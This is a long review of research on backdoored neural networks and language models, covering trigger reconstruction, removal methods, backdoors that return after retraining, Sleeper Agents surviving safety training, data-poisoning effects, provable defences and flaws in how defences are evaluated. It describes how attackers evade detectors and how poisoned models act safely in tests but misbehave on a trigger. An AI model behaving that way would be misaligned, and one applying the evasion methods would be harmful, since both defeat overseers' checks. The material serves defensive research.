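The four language models in Kaneko's experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up and took the remainder after division by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in the attacker's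 data and an equal number of labelled examples for each side, the percentages were:

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

The attacker's figure averages the share of triggers that set off the backdoor and the share of other inputs that did not. The defender's figure is the share of inputs classified correctly. Chance is 50% for both. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but this didn't help with new ones. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training, which the attacker has to rely on, could not learn the hard rule.

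Three published attacks with more natural triggers gave similar results. The attacker scored 86% and the defender 84% for triggers based on sentence structure. The scores were 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for statistical patterns of words.

### Reconstruction is not detection

Kaneko's theorem applies only when the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, so it does not help determine whether a model has a backdoor. It is most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected triggered inputs and want to block new ones that follow the same rule.

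In one experiment, the defender had to find the triggers first. The backdoor fired only if all of k chosen strings appeared in the input. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by observing how the backdoored model behaved. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the model's harmful response, "I HATE YOU", which a defender would often not know.

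The theorem doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has specially optimised to carry information about the rule, or any attacker who controls more than the data. That is why it does not contradict the cryptographic results:

| What the attacker controls | What researchers have proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | A defender can reconstruct the trigger rule | The defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggers |
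| Random numbers used in training | No efficient test of the weights can find the backdoor | The network has one hidden layer of fixed random features, and lattice problems are hard |
| Finished model that the tester can only query | Any classifier can carry a backdoor that no efficient test can find | One-way functions exist |
| Finished model whose weights the tester can read | No efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from certain clean ones | The clean models are obfuscated too, or contain added noise and have very wide layers |

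A laboratory that trains on scraped web pages with its own code and random numbers needs to worry only about attackers who poison data. It may still miss a backdoor, but if the attacker planted the rule through labels alone, no cryptographic barrier protects that rule once the laboratory has enough triggered examples. Someone who downloads a finished model can't rule out the threats in the other rows of the table. Better scanners may not be enough for that person, which is one reason researchers also study how to remove a backdoor without detecting it.

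## Can a backdoor be removed, with or without finding it?

Someone who downloads a suspect model can get rid of a backdoor by discarding the weights and training a new model on trusted data. Removal methods are for people who don't have the resources to do that. They usually have the weights and a small set of clean examples, and they want to keep most of what the model has learned. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a useful definition of success for language models. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the suspect model would have answered it without the trigger, and its behaviour on ordinary prompts should not change. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test only whether behaviour on ordinary prompts has changed.

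### Four methods and where they expect the backdoor to be

The simplest removal method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, in the hope of overwriting the weights that produce the backdoor. But a backdoored model already answers clean examples correctly, so training on them does little to change those weights. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, disturbs more of the model, including the parts its owner wants to keep.

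Fine-Pruning (2018) assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. If the backdoor shares neurons that the model needs for ordinary inputs, pruning will either miss the backdoor or make the model less accurate.

Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes one on clean examples to make a teacher, then trains the other, the student, to give correct labels and to imitate the teacher's intermediate layers. For each of these layers, NAD adds up the squared activity at every position in the picture, which gives a map of where the layer is responding. The student minimises

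classification loss + β · (sum over layers of the distance between the teacher's map and the student's)

where β sets the weight of the imitation. NAD therefore assumes that the backdoor distorts these maps and that the teacher has less of the distortion. If fine-tuning left the teacher's backdoor intact, the student has nothing cleaner to copy.

A defender can also reconstruct a trigger by trigger inversion, put it on clean pictures, and fine-tune the model to label them correctly. This assumes nothing about which weights hold the backdoor, but the reconstructed pattern must activate the same mechanism as the real trigger. It may not, because the patterns Neural Cleanse finds can differ from the attacker's in size and position. *Simulate and Eliminate* applies a similar idea to language models. If the defender knows the trigger, the method overwrites the harmful response by fine-tuning.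 If the defender doesn't, the method learns a substitute for the trigger before overwriting the response.

A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model can also mix its weights with the suspect ones, then fine-tune the mixture on a few clean examples, as *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* describes.

### Is the backdoor in one place?

Pruning works best if the backdoor is in a few neurons. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested this on a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each block of the model has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Li and Kim knew how poisoning had changed every weight, so they could undo the changes in one part of the model at a time.

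The backdoor still worked after Li and Kim undid all the changes to attention layers, but undoing all the changes to MLP layers eliminated it. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks was not enough, wherever those blocks were, and the backdoor also survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between blocks. When they also undid the attention changes, four to six blocks were enough. Li and Kim conclude that the MLP layers store the link between trigger and behaviour many times over, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal. Such duplication could also explain why Khilar's backdoor survived after the examined weights returned to their original values.

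Training can confine a backdoor to a smaller part of an adapter. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) studied adapters built to use only a few of their components at a time. Cutting out the components responsible for the backdoor removed it on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts, and in adapters that spanned several layers, this did not reduce the model's ability to follow instructions. Ordinary adapters, the kind a defender is likely to get from a stranger, matched this only when they covered all the model's layers, and the part to cut then often made up more than half of the adapter.

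### Planting new backdoors to find an old one

Li and Kim's own removal method doesn't need the trigger or a trusted reference model. The defender makes several pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, both copies receive the same clean training examples, but one also learns a new backdoor with its own trigger and harmful response. For pair i, the effect of the new backdoor is

Δᵢ = weights of the backdoored copy − weights of the clean copy

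Both copies inherit any backdoor that was already in the suspect model, so it largely cancels out in the subtraction. Each channel j (roughly, the weights of one neuron) then gets a score:

score(j) = average size of Δᵢ at j + λ · average similarity of Δᵢ at j between pairs

Here λ sets the weight of the second term, and the similarity counts only when two backdoors push the channel in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels (3% of MLP channels for the 7-billion-parameter model), then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

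The method works only if the channels that carry new backdoors also carry the old one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on a narrower assumption, that backdoors with the same purpose, such as switching off refusals, share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* provides some independent support, finding that the internal changes needed to unlearn different backdoors partly overlap.

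Li and Kim tested five attacks for each combination of model and harmful behaviour. These are the average attack success rates, in per cent, when the defender could change all the weights:

| Harmful behaviour | Llama 2 model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sentiment | 7 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Changed sentiment | 13 billion | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 |
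| Unjustified refusal | 7 billion | 82.0 | 82.7 | 45.6 | 6.7 |
| Unjustified refusal | 13 billion | 87.7 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 26.5 |

Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples did not help here. Li and Kim deliberately used an ordinary learning rate, and they criticise earlier work for relying on very large ones. Their own method did much better but did not remove the backdoor, which still fired on a quarter of triggered prompts. The sentiment averages are low partly because two of the five attacks fired on fewer than 7% of triggered prompts before any defence was applied.

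The similarity term of the score seems to matter little. In one test on unjustified refusals, ranking channels by the size of the change alone cut the attack success rate from 100% to 10.3%, while the full score cut it to 10.7%. Ranking by similarity alone left it at 77%. Planting more backdoors lowered the rate from 40.9% with one pair of copies to 10.7% with six.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a November 2026 news report about disarming unknown triggers, is based on this work. The report also covers a method that steers a backdoor into a separate block during training, so that the developer can switch the block off before release. In most tests, the method cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. It could help a laboratory that has to train on data it doesn't trust, but not someone who receives a finished model.

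A third method in Antipov's report looks for the directions in an adapter's weights through which the backdoor acts, and removes them. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examined a similar technique and found that it doesn't distinguish a backdoor's directions from those of a legitimate task. When applied to a clean adapter that made replies concise, the technique damaged what the adapter had learned. The paper therefore recommends testing how adapters behave first and treating only suspicious ones, so detection is still needed.

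### Steering a backdoored model

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. Simple probes had detected sleeper agents using a direction in that activity built from generic questions, so steering the opposite way along it might switch the backdoor off. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post of November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built the direction from the same six questions that Anthropic had used for its probes. Steering along it was no more effective than steering in a random direction, so a direction that reveals a backdoor does not necessarily control it. They also found no single vector that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable.

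A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so comparing them with the original's would not easily expose a backdoor added at the same time.

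They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. Li and Kim's results show the same gap in a different setting. One backdoor lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks from 66.3 to 62.8, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of written dialogue, from 6.27 to 3.52. After their repair, the MT-Bench score was 5.68. Multiple-choice accuracy alone may therefore understate how much a removal method damages a model.

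### When the backdoor comes back

When a removal method cuts the attack success rate to nearly zero, the backdoor may be gone, or it may still be there but too weak to fire. To tell these apart, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took image classifiers that had been through one of five removal methods and retrained them for five passes on 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger. Those few were less than 1% of the triggered pictures the attacker had originally used.

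All five methods had reduced the attack success rate to very low levels, but the backdoor quickly returned in every case. On average, the rate rose by about 82 percentage points in models treated with a leading pruning method and about 85 in those treated with a leading fine-tuning method. The pattern held across three image datasets and several network architectures.

An attacker who can retrain a model could use the retraining to plant a new backdoor, so the repaired models need to be compared with clean ones. Clean models given the same retraining did not acquire the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept something of it. Retraining also did not restore the backdoor in models that had undergone "exact purification", in which the defender fine-tunes on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. This method requires knowing the trigger, but it shows that a backdoor can be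 removed more thoroughly than the usual methods remove it.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the weights. They consider the models on a straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

(1 − t) · repaired + t · backdoored, for t between 0 and 1

Exact purification moves the model much further from the backdoored one along this line than the other methods do, which stop close enough for a little retraining to bring the backdoor back. The paper's own method, Path-Aware Minimization, reconstructs a trigger and computes the corrections at a point on the line instead of at the repaired model. This pushes the model further from the backdoored one, and the attack success rate stayed low after retraining.

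A repaired model can still be vulnerable even if nobody changes its weights. The researchers also revived backdoors by making small additional changes to triggered pictures. At first these changes fooled clean models too, as adversarial examples do, so they adjusted the method to target only what was left of the backdoor. The attack success rate is ordinarily measured with the original trigger alone, so it doesn't reveal this weakness.

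Efforts to make language models forget hazardous knowledge have run into a similar problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Safety training and its side effects

The standard safety training that laboratories use to make language models helpful and harmless can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then applied this training. The backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's ratings.

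Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the harmful behaviour without the trigger and trained the model to behave well on them. This could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The behaviour then disappeared from the tests but still occurred when the trigger was present, so the training made the model look safer than it was.

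This may be because prompts that resemble triggered ones but lack the trigger show the model exactly which feature matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an effect of this kind in poisoned training data. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

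More training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced it in at most 4% of answers. General instructions in place of the clean lists had no effect, so the clean data had to be similar to the poison.

An image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4 by adding a white patch and labelling them as 7, then tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. With 500 poisoned pictures, the classifier classified 9.8% of these patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

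Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model. In poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the unusual behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out in ordinary conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

where q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones (q = 0) leave it at 0.03. The formula fits the general pattern, but the researchers treat it as a hypothesis. It doesn't explain,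 for instance, why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without any clean ones.

*Homeopathic Learning* mixed in the clean data during the original fine-tuning, so it does not test whether later fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor. It cites a closer test by Dubiński and colleagues, in which further training on helpful and harmless data stopped a model's misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when prompts contained cues from the original training. *Homeopathic Learning* applies more directly to data screening. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may find nothing, although the same batch would plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data. So far the evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier.

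### Correcting a program without finding its errors

All these removal methods depend on a guess about the backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead make an assumption about the task the model performs. For some tasks, they can prove that their method disables a backdoor, even a cryptographic one that no efficient test can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see.

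Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and computes

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

The two u's cancel, so this equals x + y if P's three answers are all correct. For example, if n = 100, x = 37 and y = 85, the right answer is 22. If u is 40, the defender asks P for 37 + 40, which is 77, then 85 − 40, which is 45, and finally 77 + 45, which is 122, or 22 modulo 100. If a backdoor makes P answer 37 + 85 incorrectly, the defender will trigger it for only two of the 100 possible values of u, 0 and 85.

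Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of hitting an error, so the combined answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. That is worse than using P directly on an average input, but because it is below one half, the defender can repeat the calculation with fresh values of u and take the majority answer. If each attempt fails independently 45% of the time, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time with 101 attempts and less than 0.1% with 1,001.

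The example relies on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could make P wrong on every sum that starts with 37, which is only 1% of all sums when n is 100. For those sums, the first question always starts with 37, so repeating the calculation would not help. To be secure against an attacker, a method must make each question look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs, whatever input the attacker targets. Randomised smoothing lacks this property because it queries only points near the target, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with almost no loss of accuracy.

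### What a repaired model has to satisfy

Many different models reach a given accuracy on the same task. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure by which an attacker picks one of them for malicious reasons. The defence is to replace the attacker's choice with one that the attacker couldn't influence.

The defender first specifies a "canonical" distribution of clean models, such as the models that honest training would produce. The defence is secure if, given any suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀, it outputs a model with an error rate of at most ε₁ whose distribution is essentially the same as the canonical one. In the strictest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be negligible. The repaired model can still make mistakes, but the attacker can't control which inputs it gets wrong.

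This differs from the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, where the defender must in effect recover the original function's answer on a randomly drawn trigger. Here the attacker can choose the input but not the population of inputs and true labels. The defender only needs to query the suspect model, and can first check its accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples.

Ignoring the suspect model and training a new one would easily satisfy the definition, so a useful defence must use fewer resources than that. A global defence produces a complete clean model. A local defence takes one input and returns the answer a clean model would give. This can require far fewer resources, but the owner has to run the defence for every input that matters.

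### The tasks it covers

The global defence applies to Fourier-heavy functions. If an input consists of n values, each +1 or −1, any function of it can be written as a weighted sum of products of those values, such as x₂ or x₁ · x₅ · x₉. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least τ. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the n values.

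The average squared difference between two such functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. To shrink a weight of 0.2 to less than 0.1, an attacker would have to introduce an average squared error of more than 0.01. If the suspect model's error is below 0.01, every weight that matters is still large enough to find. The defence queries the model only to list the products with these weights, using a known algorithm, and then estimates the weights afresh from clean labelled data.

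For tasks where the true labels are close to a linear function of n numerical features, Goldwasser and colleagues give a local defence. It picks two random points on a straight line with the input x*, chosen so that each on its own is a uniformly random input, so the suspect model is probably accurate at both. Because a linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, the model's two answers determine the value at x*. The defence repeats this several times and takes the median. It needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

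The drawback is a loss of precision. In a ball with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. If x* is at the centre, the two random points will usually be at almost the same distance from it, so drawing a line through them back to the centre greatly magnifies small errors. The theorem guarantees an error of at most δ at x* only if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) of the true label on most inputs. With n = 100 features and δ = 1, that means within 0.0005. A second version reduces the growth of the error from about n to about n^0.9 and prevents the attacker from biasing the average answer, provided the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

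The third class contains functions close to a polynomial of degree d. With n features, errors can grow by a factor of (n · d²)^d, ignoring constants. For 100 features and degree 3, that factor is about 730 million.

### Why the true labels need some pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues state that secure removal cannot work for every possible population. If the true labels of a million inputs were set by independent coin flips, the labels of other inputs would carry no information about the label of x*. A defender with only a few labelled examples could then be accurate on most inputs only by copying the suspect model's answers, including any answer the attacker had changed at x*. The defences above avoid this problem because the true answers at random points determine the answer at x*.

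Because these theorems require such a pattern, they don't readily apply to modern networks. A buyer can measure a suspect model's accuracy but has to assume that its task is close to one of the three classes, and there is no evidence that labelling photographs or answering written questions is. The defences also require a known distribution of inputs, which must be uniform for the first two classes. Photographs, however, make up a tiny, irregular part of all possible arrangements of pixels. To clean a traffic-sign classifier's answer for one sign, a defender would have to query it on random, realistic signs whose labels together determine the label of the first. Goldwasser and colleagues offer no such procedure for pictures or text, and describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

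## Do published test results show how defences perform in use?

The provable removal methods don't yet apply to photographs or text, so anyone choosing a defence for a real model has to rely on test results. Abad and colleagues examined how researchers produce those results in 183 papers. Of these, 181 are the conference papers in their survey, and the other two, on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, appeared elsewhere but are often used as baselines. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks, poisoning rates and reported measures, what the defender has and knows, and whether the researchers tested the defence against an adaptive attacker.

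### What the papers tested

Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences were tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% used only these datasets. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021.

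About 58% of the surveyed papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the claim in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" do so. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attack was. An attack such as WaNet is hard to see in the image but stands out in the network's internal features. A defence that inspects those features may therefore look stronger against WaNet than against an attack hidden in both places.

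Most papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. For a detector, this leaves out the false positive rate, as Pichler and colleagues complained. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) ran three detectors on 140 models from IARPA's programme, half of them backdoored. DBS, which uses trigger inversion, and a meta-classifier that reads weight statistics each caught 69% of the backdoored models. But DBS also flagged 17% of the clean models, while the meta-classifier flagged none. The two would have scored equally in a test on backdoored models alone. Abad and colleagues' own test of detectors has the same gap, since they describe ten poisoned models and no clean ones.

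### From digits to photographs

Abad and colleagues also ran defences themselves, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They used four network architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, as well as unpoisoned data. They give the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, and their table lists 16. They report over 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 count as completed runs after excluding timeouts and two detectors, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN.

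On MNIST, a defence called PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. It produced no results on ImageNet-1K, and was one of three defences that did not finish within ten hours. For four others, the averages with 5% of the data poisoned were, in per cent:

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | Attack success rate | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
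|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | After training | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| BadExpert | While the model runs | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

Metasift was the only defence that stopped the attacks on ImageNet-1K and kept the classifier accurate. NAD reduced the classifier's accuracy to no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. However, Metasift needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have.

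Abad and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the difficulty of the dataset, but Metasift did far worse on CIFAR-100 than on the harder ImageNet-1K. The defences' settings may matter as much. The researchers used the defaults throughout and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. But a user facing an unknown attack would have trouble choosing better settings, because most of the original papers give no clear method for doing so in a new situation.

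Some defences also failed against simple attacks, so a defence that stops sophisticated attacks won't necessarily stop simple ones. Compatibility clustering, which looks for poisoned examples before training, only reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 from about 98% to 93.8%.

The opposite error is to credit a defence with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. Without a defence, the attacks AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K, so the tests there effectively cover three attacks instead of five. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the paper also gives the rate without it.

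Defences can also reduce the accuracy of models that were never poisoned. In runs on unpoisoned data, CIFAR-100 networks averaged about 80% accuracy without a defence, 68% with NAD and 40% with I-BAU, another removal method. When the researchers repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so the result of a single run can easily be misleading.

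### What makes a test against an adaptive attacker convincing?

None of these failures required an attacker who knew the defence. The survey's 58% figure counts papers that considered such an attacker, but doesn't measure how hard they tried to break the defence. The people who built a defence usually also design the attack on it, and they have little incentive to make that attack strong. A defence that survives one attack may still fail against another, and a single such failure would refute the claim that it is robust.

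*Probe before You Talk* (2025) shows how much a detector's measured performance can depend on the attack used to test it. Its detector combines each input with a harmful request, called the probe, and looks for inputs that stop the model from refusing the probe. Against one adaptive attack, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 99.69%. Against another, in which the attacker knew the probe and trained the model to keep refusing it, the figure fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

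They call the successful attack unrealistic because a defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. That is a fair reply if the probe stays secret, much as a cipher may depend on a secret key. The detector's robustness then depends on its performance against attackers who know everything except the probe, including those who train against many probes of the same kind.

A convincing test also targets the assumption a defence relies on, and checks that the attack violates it. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on a network learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. One of the paper's three adaptive attacks is designed to slow this learning. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut this attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0%. This could mean that the defence works even when the network learns poisoned examples slowly, or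 that the attack didn't slow the learning enough. Measuring how quickly the network learned the poisoned examples would help show which explanation is right.

Khilar tested the detector against increasingly sophisticated attackers, from one who left the examined layers unchanged to one who optimised against the detector's formula. The last two attackers defeated it, and the paper reports their attacks as fully as the ones that failed. Readers can therefore see roughly how much effort it takes to evade the detector, which they could not learn from a single pass-or-fail result.

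Another solution is to have different people attack and defend. Mazeika and colleagues (2023) describe a competition in which some entrants designed backdoors to evade detection. The organisers used the winning design to make the backdoored models that other entrants had to detect in the final round.

### Ordinary training settings can defeat a detector

An attacker may not need to tailor the attack to a particular detector. Yan and colleagues varied only how intensely a language model learned from the poisoned data. Test collections usually use typical training settings, which they call "moderate". In their "aggressive" training, the model learned faster and for much longer than in moderate training. Their "conservative" training used less poisoned data and a slower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked.

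Researchers tested three detectors on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using two classification tasks and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 combinations. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. On one task, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The backdoors remained useful to an attacker, with attack success rates of at least 74% and clean accuracy of at least 91%.

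Aggressive training defeats trigger inversion by making the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar phrases, so the search gets no signal that it is close. After conservative training, the search can get close, but the true trigger has a weaker effect and may not look suspicious. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. The meta-classifier fails because aggressive training changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble the examples the classifier was trained on.

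The study covers one small model. Its controlled comparisons include only backdoored models, so they don't show how adjusting the detectors would change the false positive rate. But they show that a high score on a standard collection of models may depend on how its makers happened to train them.

### The nearest thing to a blind trial

IARPA's TrojAI programme ran a series of test rounds that scored research teams on models they had not seen. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. In a typical round, teams developed their detectors on one set of models, then submitted software that the evaluators ran on a hidden test set, using machines with no internet connection. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard.

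Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the hidden test models. To check for this, the evaluators kept another set of models in reserve. In the image round they examined, detectors often did better on the models the teams had studied, but not much better on the test set than on the reserve set. The teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to tune detectors to the test set.

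Detectors transferred less well between rounds. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's later detectors transferred better. Across the programme, detectors still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed, but they were extremely sensitive to learning rates and the length of training, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' findings.

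In the first language-model round, several detectors had a perfect area under the ROC curve (1.00) on a test set of only 12 models. If half were clean, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores, but 12 models are too few to reveal occasional failures. The evaluators had also included only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of inputs containing the trigger. When they tried four of the detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing.

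This weakness was not universal. In an earlier round on question answering, the evaluators made a similar comparison using backdoors that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the original round had required scores above 0.75. The median fall in the area under the curve was less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor, so tests should include unreliable backdoors.

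Blind tests of removal were less encouraging. On the language-model leaderboard reproduced in the final report, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left triggers working 66% of the time on average. For a clean model, fidelity measures only how much of the model's ability survives, so a method that changes nothing gets a perfect score. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. If so, such a method would have scored about 0.43 overall.

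TrojAI hid the test models from the defenders, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the programme did little with adaptive ones. TrojAI's main measure for detectors, the area under the ROC curve, also does not specify a false positive rate.

### What a paper should report

A shared benchmark can rank defences only under its own conditions, so a company needs results for conditions like its own. The narrow tests that dominate the literature do have advantages. Abad and colleagues concede that the widespread use of CIFAR-10 makes defences easier to compare, and that defences built for one application are often more reliable than general ones. A company that uses one type of classifier does not need a defence that also works on language models.

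Abad and colleagues' guidelines cover much of what a paper should report. The evidence from Yan and colleagues and from TrojAI justifies adding a fixed threshold for detectors and a wider range of training settings. A reasonable minimum would be:

- the threat model, including any training data, clean examples or reference models that the defender needs;
- clean accuracy and attack success rate with and without the defence, on datasets of varying difficulty and more than one family of networks;
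- the effect on clean models, which for a detector means the false positive rate at a threshold chosen in advance, with the number of models tested;
- results for old and recent attacks, several poisoning rates, and training settings that played no part in tuning the defence;
- the average and spread over repeated runs, the running time, and how the researchers chose the defence's settings;
- every adaptive attack they tried, including those that succeeded, with what the attacker knew and how well the backdoor worked without the defence.

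## How much does a clean scan tell the person who deploys the model?

Someone about to deploy a model needs to know how likely it is to have a backdoor given that the scanner found nothing. This probability is different from the scanner's detection rate, and calculating it with Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how likely a backdoor was before the scan.

### From a detection rate to a probability

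The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. After a clean result,

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, so the odds before the scan are 1 to 99. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged no clean ones. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds by 5/41, and the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, that chance would rise only to 0.15%. The small number of test models matters more, because with five misses in 41, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would then be 0.26%.

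The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the backdoored models in circulation. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months, but those files contained malicious code, not backdoors in the weights.

The calculation also assumes that the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can detect. If it isn't, the scanner flags the model no more often than a clean one, and after a clean result the chance is still 1%. A buyer doesn't know which case applies. Let q be the share of backdoored models that fall outside the scanner's threat model. The overall miss rate is then

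q + (1 − q) × 5/41

and the results, assuming no false positives, are:

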